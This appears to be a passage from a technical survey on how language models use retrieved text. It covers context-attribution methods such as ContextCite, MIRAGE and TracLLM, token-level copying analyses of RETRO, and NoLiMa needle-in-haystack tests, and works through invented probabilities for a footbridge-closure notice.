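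In a separate check, Hou and colleagues replaced 75% of a text's tokens at random. Similarity measured by shared wording fell from 1.00 to 0.26, but embedding similarity fell only to 0.95. They count this in favour of embeddings. But replacing that many tokens at random should destroy most of the meaning, so the embedding score may reflect little more than the general topic.

Three other models then answered the same ten questions, and Hou and colleagues scored the system's predictions against the existing labels. They also compared the system's window search with a simpler method that matches each answer sentence against every input sentence.

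| Model that wrote the answers | Sentences | Window search | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 79.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65 | 72.3% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 | 65.7% | 57.1% |

The simpler method did worse because of coincidental matches. A typical web page had 1,000 to 6,000 sentences and the user's request had two or three, so the closest sentence was often on the web page by chance. Window search reduces this problem by considering only one candidate per document. The same bias can affect any method that compares a long source with a short one.

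These accuracy figures come from only 63 sentences, so a score of 79.4% has a 95% interval from about 68% to 88%. The true uncertainty is larger because the sentences come from only ten questions. When Hou and colleagues joined the cases into longer sessions, accuracy was between 55% and 63%. The method also compares texts without measuring whether the source influenced the output. If a model states a fact from parametric memory that happens to be in the source, the system may well link the statement to it.

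### Removing parts of the source

Influence attribution avoids that mistake by changing the text given to the model. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random parts of the source and measures how the probability of the original answer changes.

1. Divide the source into *d* parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random set of parts to keep, and record the choice as a list *v* of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
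3. Have the model compute *f*(*v*), the probability that it would write the original answer with only those parts of the source in front of it.
4. Repeat with other random choices, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the results from the choices.

The formula doesn't predict the probability directly, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. It predicts the log odds:

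log [*f*(*v*) ÷ (1 − *f*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₔ*v*ₔ

Each weight *w* is the score of one part of the source, and *b* is the predicted value when the model is given none of the source. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a source of 98 sentences.

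ContextCite can also trace part of an answer. Suppose the system retrieved the Orsel notice and a sentence about the town's Saturday market, and a tester wants to trace the word "corroded" in the reworded answer. Suppose also that the model gives "corroded" a probability of 0.60 with the notice and 0.02 without it, whether or not the market sentence is included. The log odds are then 0.41 and −3.89, so the notice gets a weight of about 4.3, which LASSO would shrink slightly, and the market sentence gets zero. The notice could get a similar weight for the word "rust" in the copied answer, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the word appears in the source.

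| Answer | Longest run of words shared with the notice | Probable effect of removing the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 16 | Much less likely |
| Reworded | 1 | Much less likely |
| From memory | 1 | As likely as before, or more |
| Drawing a consequence | 2 ("4 May") | Less likely |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions about Wikipedia articles and summarized news stories. They removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. With only 32 runs, ContextCite did as well as or better than the alternatives they tried, including attention weights and embedding similarity. This measure suits ContextCite, which is also based on removing text. A more independent check used planted instructions that were known to have changed the model's answer. ContextCite ranked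 the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

The formula adds up separate effects, so it fits poorly when sentences depend on each other. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that simpler methods handle badly. In the first, one sentence states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie, so a method that shows it one sentence at a time would miss both. In the second, two sentences each give the release date of a television series. Removing either one changes little, so leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time, gives both a low score. The same would happen if the system retrieved the Orsel notice and a newspaper report of the closure. ContextCite is less prone to this problem because its random choices sometimes remove both.

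### Comparing predictions token by token

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) present a token-level method called MIRAGE in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. MIRAGE first finds the answer tokens that depended on the source, then the source tokens that affected them.

For each token of the answer, MIRAGE has the model predict the next token twice, once with the source and once without it. Both times, the model sees the question and the answer as written up to that point. The difference between the predictions at position *i* is their KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

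*m*ᵢ = sum over all tokens *t* of *P*with(*t*) × log [*P*with(*t*) ÷ *P*without(*t*)]

MIRAGE flags a token if its *m* is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer. A tester can instead set the threshold using human-labelled examples.

Take the words "when inspectors discovered", after which the reworded answer continues with "corroded". Suppose that with the notice the model gives "corroded" a probability of 0.60, "cracks" 0.10 and everything else 0.30. Without the notice, the figures are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.48. Treating everything else as one outcome, the divergence is

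0.60 × log(0.60 ÷ 0.02) + 0.10 × log(0.10 ÷ 0.50) + 0.30 × log(0.30 ÷ 0.48) ≈ 1.74

Once the answer contains "corroded", the model may give the next word, "cables", a high probability even without the notice. If that probability is 0.70 with the notice and 0.60 without it, the divergence is only about 0.02. MIRAGE would then leave "cables" unflagged, although the model may well have taken the fact from the notice. The method can miss later words that depend on the same fact because the words already written carry information from the source.

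In the second step, MIRAGE compares each flagged token with the one the model would have preferred without the source, here "cracks". For every source token *j*, it computes

*a*ⱼ = size of the gradient of [*p*("corroded") − *p*("cracks")] with respect to the embedding of token *j*

The gradient measures how much the gap between the two probabilities would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. MIRAGE keeps the source tokens with the highest values, either the top three or the top 5%. A high value for "rust" would link it to "corroded", which exact matching could not do.

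The first step requires two passes through the model, and the second adds one backward pass, which computes gradients, for each flagged token. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they can only use through a company's website. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of removing a word.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgements on 1,144 examples in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with the human judges 83.4% of the time with its automatic threshold and 86.7% with a threshold set on labelled examples. A model trained to judge whether one text supports another reached 84.2% when given English translations. But the human judges assessed whether a document supported the answer, not whether it had influenced the model, so their agreement is only indirect evidence that MIRAGE identifies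 the documents that influenced the answer.

One case in the MIRAGE paper shows how shared wording can cause errors in other methods. A model wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms, while the retrieved document said that entering the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. Both the model's own citation and the support-judging model linked the sentence to this document. MIRAGE linked it to no document, which may be correct, but a score below the threshold doesn't rule out a weaker influence.

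### Shapley values, group search and attention

Other methods balance accuracy and computation differently. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average difference a part of the source makes when added to every possible combination of the other parts. It accounts for both redundant sentences and sentences that have an effect only together. But each added part doubles the number of combinations, so an exact calculation is impractical for a long source.

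*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this computation by using a simpler predictor in place of the language model. The method stores every token of the source with an embedding of the words before it. For each token of the answer, it finds the places in the source where the preceding words are most similar and checks whether the same token comes next. In the tested version, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the source. With Llama 3 8B, the method picked the right passage for 92.5% of 1,319 examples in which people had marked where short answers came from. A method that compares the model's internal representations of tokens got 83.9%.

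TokenShapley is therefore partly a matching method. A source token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token, so "rust" would receive none for "corroded". The method is better suited to names, numbers and dates, which answers usually repeat exactly.

TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues, reduces the computation that removal-based scoring needs for long inputs. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it divides them into ten groups and scores each group. It then keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in two and repeats until each group holds one passage. Because one passage may matter only when another is present, TracLLM measures each group's effect in different combinations and averages only the largest effects. In one test, it found 89% of the malicious passages that an attack had planted among the retrieved documents. Leave-one-out scoring normally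 needs a separate run for every part of the source. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how many runs are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. Averaging them over all heads gave results close to ContextCite's on Llama-3-8B but much worse ones on Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead used ablations to learn how much weight to give each head. Once trained, their method needs no ablations for new answers. It was about as accurate as methods that run many ablations for each answer, and it used several times less computation.

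### What an influence score leaves open

A low score can mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of this training. They applied ContextCite, TokenShapley, TracLLM and AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out.

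The training changed which passages scored highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned from. At best, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods weren't designed for this task, so the result depends partly on the rules they used to turn scores into labels.

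Trinh and colleagues treat a low score for a useful passage as a failure, as would someone checking whether the passage supports the answer. In a test of integration, though, the low score may be correct, because a model that would have given the same answer without the passage may not have used it. A no-source baseline helps distinguish a tracing failure from a correct low score, and using invented facts largely avoids the problem.

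A high score is also ambiguous. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the input, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The increase could be tenfold to a hundredfold, though such irrelevant words usually started with very low probabilities. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models and found the same effect for whole sentences, including false ones such as "Tokyo is part of France". The effect was weaker in larger models.

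Part of the score for a copied answer may therefore come just from its words appearing in the source. Reworded answers are better evidence in this respect, because "corroded" doesn't appear in the notice and can't gain from repetition. But the model may have learned that "corroded" often appears in texts that mention rust and cables, and that association could raise the word's probability even if the model hadn't encoded what the inspectors found.

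The model could also misread the notice. Suppose it answered, "Yes. Inspectors checked the cables on 4 May and found them sound." Removing the notice would make this answer much less likely, so ContextCite would give the notice a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used such scores to pick out the sentences that had most influenced a model's answer. They then gave the model only those sentences and asked whether the answer was correct. The model judged its own answers better this way than when it had the whole source.

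An influence score for the original notice can't show whether the model understood the text, misread it, or relied on word association. A tester could learn more by changing the notice to "The Orsel footbridge stayed open on 4 May after an inspection found no rust in its cables." If the model still writes about corroded cables, the words "rust" and "cables" probably influenced it more than the sentence's meaning did.

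## Can token tracing show that a gain from retrieval is copying?

Token matching can also show which words become easier for a model to predict once it has retrieved passages. If only words that appear in the passages become easier, copying is a likely explanation. But a model that understood the passages would often use the same words, so knowing which words became easier isn't enough to tell whether the model copied them.

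*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, RETRO, a language model trained to use retrieved passages. RETRO processes text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a search program finds the database passages with the closest embeddings. Each result contains a similar chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. Extra attention layers let the model use these results while it predicts the next chunk. With a database of about 1.75 trillion tokens, a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters outperformed a model with 178 billion on most parts of a large test collection.

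A database of that size often contains near-copies of the test text. Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, RETRO retrieved two copies of the play and continued the scene almost perfectly. With retrieval switched off, it made up a dialogue in which Francisco keeps repeating "Approach me not".

To check how much of the gain came from such copies, Borgeaud and colleagues found the ten closest training passages to each chunk of test text and measured the longest run of tokens the chunk shared with any of them. They then recalculated the scores using only chunks with little overlap. RETRO still did better than a similar model without retrieval on chunks whose longest shared run was at most 8 tokens. They took this as a sign that RETRO did more than copy and could generalise from the database and its parametric memory together.

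But a limit of 8 shared tokens in a row allows a lot of copying. A 64-token chunk within this limit could share 56 tokens with a passage, in seven runs of eight. A score for the whole chunk also can't show whether the shared tokens or the new ones became easier to predict.

### Sorting tokens by overlap

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, looked at individual tokens instead. They trained their own version of RETRO and, for each token of the test text, measured *n*, the length of the longest run of tokens that ends at that token and also appears in a passage the model is reading. A token that appears in none of the passages has an *n* of 0.

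Suppose the model is predicting a news story, and the search has returned the Orsel notice: "The Orsel footbridge was closed on 4 May after an inspection found rust in its cables." The story continues, "Inspectors closed the Orsel footbridge on 4 May because of corrosion." Counting each word as a token and ignoring capitals gives these values:

| *n* | Words in the story |
|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors, because, of, corrosion |
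| 1 | closed, the, on |
| 2 | Orsel, 4 |
| 3 | footbridge, May |

"May" has an *n* of 3 because "on 4 May" is in the notice but "footbridge on 4 May" is not.

Norlund and colleagues then compared the model's loss on each token with retrieval on and off. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is close to zero for a confident, correct prediction. With invented probabilities, the calculation for three of the words looks like this:

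| Word | *n* | Probability without the notice | Probability with the notice | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| because | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.92 |
| corrosion | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

In the notice, "4 May" comes before "after". A model that copies would therefore give "after" a high probability and "because" a lower one, which explains the negative value.

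In the real experiment, retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall. The reduction was 3% on Wikipedia articles but 42% on GitHub code, where the overlap with retrieved text is higher. With retrieval on, the average loss for tokens with an *n* of 5 was 6% of the loss for tokens with no overlap. That comparison probably overstates the effect of retrieval, because the fifth word of a stock phrase is easy to predict even without retrieval.

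Comparing the same token with retrieval on and off avoids this problem, and the gain was still associated with overlap. Retrieval reduced the total loss at every value of *n* above zero, and when *n* was 3 or more, almost no tokens became harder to predict. Among tokens with no overlap, some became easier to predict and others harder, and the net effect was slightly negative. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains came almost exclusively from copying tokens verbatim.

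### How far the result supports copying

The experiment is good evidence that the gains fell on overlapping tokens, but weaker evidence that the model copied them. Names and dates usually stay the same when someone restates a fact, so a model that had understood when the Orsel bridge closed would also assign "4 May" a higher probability, and the analysis would count that gain as overlap.

Low values of *n* are especially hard to interpret. In the example, "closed" has an *n* of 1 because the notice uses it after a different word, so a gain on "closed" can't come from continuing a shared run. It might come from models' tendency to favour any word already in their input, or from the model using what the notice means. The word "the" also has an *n* of 1, but it begins a longer shared run.

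A negative total at zero overlap doesn't rule out semantic integration either. In the invented example, the notice makes "corrosion" twice as probable although the word isn't in it, but the loss on "because" is larger, so the total for the two words is negative. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever a model makes the words in the passage more likely, the other words together become less likely. Even so, if RETRO had often used the meaning of passages to predict words that weren't in them, it would probably have shown some net gain at zero overlap.

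Norlund and colleagues also sorted tokens from all the test text, not just the low-overlap chunks that Borgeaud and colleagues had relied on. Norlund and colleagues' result therefore weakens the earlier argument but doesn't directly repeat its test.

The experiment used a model similar to RETRO's 425-million-parameter version and a database of 52 billion tokens, about 2.5% the size of the original. Borgeaud and colleagues had found that the gain from retrieval stayed roughly constant as models grew to 7 billion parameters, which gives some reason to expect a similar pattern in larger models. But the same total gain could come from different tokens in those models.

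Norlund and colleagues couldn't afford to train a separate model without retrieval, so their baseline was the same model with its retrieval layers removed. A model trained with retrieved passages may store less information in its own weights, which would make retrieval look more useful than it is. In the original RETRO experiments, though, the two kinds of baseline scored almost the same.

### Changing which passages the model reads

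Researchers can test the copying explanation more directly by changing the overlap. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) first examined the gain on each chunk in a RETRO model of about 630 million parameters. The gain had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of shared tokens, but only 0.33 with embedding similarity.

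They then replaced the embedding search with BM25, the word-matching score that OLMoTrace also uses, without retraining the model. They measured the results in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

| Passages given to the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.00 |
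| Chosen by embedding | 10.87 |
| 1,000 closest by embedding, re-ranked by BM25 | 10.46 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 8.95 |

The model benefited from passages with more words in common. But a search for rare shared words may also find passages that are more relevant, such as another report about the same bridge. Doostmohammadi and colleagues didn't compare passages with the same content and different wording, so their experiment can't separate the effect of shared words from the effect of relevance.

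Other retrieval systems also depend heavily on overlap. kNN-LM, for example, mixes a model's predictions with the tokens that followed similar text in a database. When *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) removed runs of eight or more tokens that also appeared in the test data, most of kNN-LM's gain on Wikipedia text disappeared. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) found that retrieval helped less as the filter for shared text became stricter, but still helped when no shared run was longer than eight words. The paper attributes the remaining gain to similarity in meaning, the same inference Borgeaud and colleagues made, but shorter shared runs could again explain some of it.

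### Training with less overlap, then with paraphrases

Overlap may matter even more while a model is learning to use retrieval. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's retrieval layers to an existing 345-million-parameter model. They trained several copies, each with a different cap on how many tokens a retrieved passage could share with the 64-token chunk used to search for it. They then tested all the copies without a cap.

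Models trained with a cap of 31 shared tokens or lower gained little from retrieval. Those with a cap of 37 or higher learned to use it and eventually reached a perplexity of about 5.6, compared with 10 or more for the others. Models trained on passages with little overlap therefore mostly failed to learn to use the passages at all, rather than learning to use their meaning.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the search chunk. Models that used retrieval reached their best perplexity after about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000, using 40% less data. Their best perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1. On a question-answering test, they did about as well as models trained without paraphrases.

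The models' faster learning with paraphrases is no evidence of semantic integration across different wordings, because the paraphrases kept much of the original text. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann instructed the paraphrasing model to keep the length, the structure and the exact order of the information. They wanted enough shared wording to make the models use retrieval sooner. For the models with the lowest cap, adding paraphrases raised the average overlap from 6 tokens to 28. The paraphrases also restated the chunk that the model had just read, so they added no new facts about the chunk it had to predict.

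Overlap doesn't explain everything, however. With paraphrases added, the model capped at fewer than 25 tokens had nearly the same average overlap as the model with no effective cap (about 36 versus about 35), but it answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 11%. One possible reason is that a paraphrase of the previous chunk doesn't help with the next chunk, while many natural passages with high overlap do, because they continue in the same way as the test text.

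### Training with very different wording

In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) used paraphrases to supply the facts in retrieved text without letting the model copy the wording. They trained small models (8.5 to 98 million parameters) to fill in words missing from Wikipedia articles. Some of the models also received a full paraphrase of the text. The instructions for the paraphrasing model were to make each version look as different as possible, and they allowed it to change the order of words or sentences.

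On average, the paraphrases scored 13% on BLEU, which measures shared words and short phrases, and 7% once names and digits were removed. Each pair's embeddings remained close, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88.

Samuel and colleagues then removed the retrieval layers and tested what the models had learned. On one large test of stored facts, the biggest model scored 53.6% when trained without paraphrases and 41.5% when trained with them. Replacing a quarter of the paraphrases with unrelated text raised the lower score to 48.3%. The models trained with paraphrases did slightly better on most grammar tests but were worse at using information from earlier in a long passage.

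The lower scores for stored facts suggest that these models had relied on the paraphrases during training. This is better evidence that models use reworded text than the faster learning in the 2025 experiment. But the paraphrases still contained many of the original names and numbers, which are often the answers in tests of factual knowledge, and a model could have copied them.

Training on reworded text didn't stop the models from copying, either. Samuel and colleagues tested the models on predicting the last word of a passage while supplying the complete passage, including the missing word, through the retrieval layers. Accuracy rose to between 97% and 99%.

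### Why the results may not apply to current models

RETRO's training and tests mostly involved continuing documents, and copying is very effective when a retrieved passage continues the same way as the document. Answering a question requires the model to pick out the relevant information, even if it then copies the answer. After further training on questions, the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO answered 45.5% of a test set correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieved passages. The analysis of document text can't show how RETRO achieved that gain.

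Perplexity in a small model is also a poor guide to how well a larger one answers questions. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and placed five retrieved passages before each question. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller models, but it improved multiple-choice accuracy more in larger models with more training. Current models are far larger than these, and they usually read the source in the same sequence as the question, without RETRO's separate retrieval layers.

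Retrieval can help in ways that don't involve repeating a run of text. *Latent learning* (2025) tested models on statements that reversed the order of ones they had learned. Training with retrieval helped, but only when the retrieved documents were relevant. A reversed statement may use the same words as the original, but a model wouldn't produce it by continuing the original sentence.

In more recent models, heavy copying can even accompany worse performance. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on reasoning problems with long sources. Accuracy was lower when more of the ten-token runs in a model's output matched the source. Harder problems might cause both the copying and the errors, but copying probably does not explain the correct answers. However, in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) altered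 models' internal activity and found it easier to make them copy from a source than to make them return to parametric memory.

A stronger version of the RETRO analysis would give a current model each passage in its original wording and in a paraphrase with very little overlap. For many of the target tokens, the paraphrase would reduce *n* from a high value to zero. If the paraphrase still made those tokens easier to predict, verbatim copying couldn't explain the gain.

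## How well do models find information when the question and the source share no words?

The copying studies measured the words shared by the source and the answer. Words shared by the question and the source matter too, because they can lead a model to the relevant sentence. Needle tests measure how well models find that sentence. Researchers hide it (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and ask the model about it. In the best-known version, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", and nine of its ten words also occur in the needle.

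*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. This is a one-hop question, because the model has to connect the opera house to Dresden to find the needle. A harder, two-hop question about the same needle is which character has been to the state of Saxony, where the model also has to connect Dresden to Saxony.

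The measure of overlap was ROUGE-1 precision, here roughly the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant text. It was 0.069 for NoLiMa and 0.905 for the standard needle test.

### How the test works

NoLiMa has 58 question-needle pairs. Modarressi and colleagues made five haystacks by joining short excerpts from books, and placed each needle at 26 depths in each haystack. That gives 58 × 5 × 26 = 7,540 tests at each text length.

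A haystack made from novels can contain another answer to the question, such as a second character who travels to Dresden, or words that draw the model to the wrong place. Modarressi and colleagues therefore searched the haystacks for words close in meaning to those in the questions, used a language model to look for passages that suggested a different answer, and removed the problem passages.

Each model also gets a base score, measured on texts of at most 1,000 tokens. A high base score means the model can connect the question to the source in a short text. If its accuracy falls in longer texts, missing knowledge is probably not the reason.

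GPT-4o, the best of the 13 models in the main comparison, fell from a base score of 99.3% to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Eleven of the 13 fell below half their base scores at that length, although their developers advertised support for at least 128,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest text at which it keeps at least 85% of its base score. For GPT-4o this was 8,000 tokens.

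### Putting the shared words back

To check whether accuracy dropped in long texts simply because long texts are hard, Modarressi and colleagues kept the needles and haystacks but restored some of the shared words. When the question named the opera house directly, Llama 3.3 70B answered almost perfectly even at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy also recovered strongly when they kept the original question but listed several characters' names as possible answers, including the name in the needle. The second result is harder to interpret, because a list of names also makes guessing easier.

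They then added a distracting sentence that contained the question's keyword but had nothing to do with the answer. A sentence about a newspaper article on Dresden would be an example. With this distraction, GPT-4o's effective length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the models of early 2025 relied heavily on matching words to find information in a long text.

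Models did better when they reasoned in writing before answering, especially on two-hop questions, but their accuracy still fell as the context got longer. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from a base score of 99.9% to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

Written reasoning may help partly by introducing words that the needle contains. A model that writes "Dresden is home to the Semper Opera House" can then find the needle by matching words. The model still had to supply the connection from memory, so it did more than copy. But a good score with reasoning doesn't show that the model could locate the needle by meaning alone.

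### Results for newer models

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Modarressi and colleagues later added GPT-4.1, which scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a small part of NoLiMa, with texts of up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens.

The test used two facts, that one character is lactose intolerant and that another is vegan. Each fact was worded in two ways, which made four needles. A one-hop question about the vegan is who can't eat fish-based meals. The two-hop version is who can't eat Brandade, and the model has to know that Brandade is a fish dish. Each needle appeared at four depths, so every score is out of 16.

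| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 1 million | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

GPT-5 hardly got worse as texts got longer, even at about eight times the length at which most of the earlier models had failed. It dates from 2025, so the best current models probably do at least as well. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, still got worse with length, as the earlier models had.

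A score of 15 out of 16 would have a 95% interval from about 70% to nearly 100% even if the cases were independent, but they all come from only two facts. The selection may also be easier than the full benchmark. GPT-4o got 14 of the 16 two-hop questions right at 100,000 characters (about 25,000 tokens), better than its results on the full set at similar lengths would suggest.

Small models are still poor at finding text that is related to the question but shares no words with it. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, ran NoLiMa on four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.2% and Qwen3-4B scored 4.0%. Yet Qwen3-4B was almost perfect at finding matching text, averaging 99.6% on a test where it had to find one exact key among many similar ones in texts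 of up to 64,000 tokens.

### What a NoLiMa score leaves open

NoLiMa questions require knowledge of the world as well as an understanding of paraphrase. "Shut" and "closed" mean the same thing when applied to a bridge, but to connect "Dresden" with "the Semper Opera House", a model needs to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The Orsel notice reports rust in the footbridge's cables. A paraphrased question about it would be "On what date did the bridge for walkers shut?" A question in the style of NoLiMa would be "Which structure contains iron or steel?", because the model has to know that iron and steel rust.

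A model could therefore fail NoLiMa and still handle ordinary rewording well. Base scores only partly solve this problem. GPT-4o's base score of 99.3% shows that it had the necessary knowledge and could apply it in a short text. But recalling a fact may become harder when the prompt contains 32,000 tokens of fiction, and a model with a low base score may not know some of the facts.

The other limit is that the answer, "Yuki", appears in the needle, so a model that has found the needle only has to copy one word. A high score on NoLiMa is good evidence that a model can locate information that shares no words with the question, but it doesn't show whether the model could restate that information.

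A model could also choose Yuki because the opera house is strongly associated with Dresden, without working out what the sentence says about her. If the needle said that Yuki had always wanted to see the Semper Opera House but had never left Japan, a model that relied on association would probably still answer "Yuki". Filtering the haystacks makes this shortcut easier because it leaves the needle as the only sentence connected with the question.

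### Asking for the evidence as well

A correct name doesn't show where the model got it, so Banerjee and colleagues numbered the lines of each text and had the models cite the lines that supported their answers. An answer earned full credit only if the name was right and the cited lines included the needle.

On two-hop questions at a million characters, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right name and cited the correct line (the needle) in 15 of 16 cases. GPT-5 gave the right name in 14 cases and also cited the needle in 13 of them. For these models, a correct answer nearly always came with the correct line. However, a citation is text the model writes, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that a model can give a plausible answer and cite irrelevant or incomplete evidence.

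Requiring citations also changed the models' answers. Gemini 3 Flash's two-hop score at a million characters rose from 13 to 15, while GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B usually did worse.

In another version, the text also contained the missing piece of knowledge, such as a sentence saying that Brandade is made with salted cod, so the models had two sentences to find and cite. On average they named the right character 76.2% of the time but gave both the name and the complete evidence only 49.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character in 64.6% of cases and the sentence about the food in only 21.4%. It probably knew what Brandade was and may not have needed the second sentence, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a model overlooked something.

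Banerjee and colleagues planted a false fact, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, so that a model relying on its own knowledge would have no reason to think that a vegan can't eat falafel. Average accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 69.2%, which suggests that the models often used the false sentence. But some may have picked the vegan simply because the question was about food and no other character had a relevant diet.

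### Is the difficulty in finding or in reading?

In the title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper, "retrieval" mostly refers to the search program that selects passages for the model. Like the model, a search program has trouble when the question and the source share no words. Banerjee and colleagues divided a haystack of a million characters into 5,671 pieces and measured how many top-ranked pieces the search had to return to include the planted sentence for every one-hop question. BM25, which matches words, needed 307, and an embedding search needed 104. A reranker, a model that reads the question together with each candidate passage, ranked the right piece first every time. For two-hop questions, which required finding two planted sentences, even the reranker needed 149 pieces.

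The main evidence for the title's claim comes from questions that each require two to four facts from news articles. The top ten passages from an embedding search included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all of the needed facts for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from those passages and 86% correctly when given the full text of every needed article along with 20 other articles.

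That comparison favours reading the full articles, because the search program had to look through 609 articles, while in the other condition the researchers supplied the right ones. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the gap includes the effect of searching the whole collection.

In a cleaner experiment with questions about research papers, Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before computing the embeddings. The answering model's input changed only in which paragraphs the search selected. The share of questions for which the search found all the evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. All five models then gave better answers, and GPT-5's score on answerable questions rose from 0.473 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the search program was one important source of error. But reading can still be difficult after the search succeeds. In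 the news test, GPT-5 received every needed article and gave a correct answer with complete citations only 28% of the time.

The NoLiMa results separate the two steps a little better, because the needle is always in the text. At 10,000 characters, GLM-5.2 answered all 16 one-hop questions correctly but only 10 of the 16 two-hop questions, with the same needles in the same places. So it could find and use those sentences when the question was close enough in meaning. In the six errors, "Brandade" may not have led it to the sentence about the vegan, or it may have found that sentence but failed to connect the two. Asking the models for up to three sentences of reasoning along with their citations raised two-hop accuracy for every model, by an average of 12.3 points, which fits either explanation.

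Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that models can fail to use information even when they can locate it. They inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. When this padding brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

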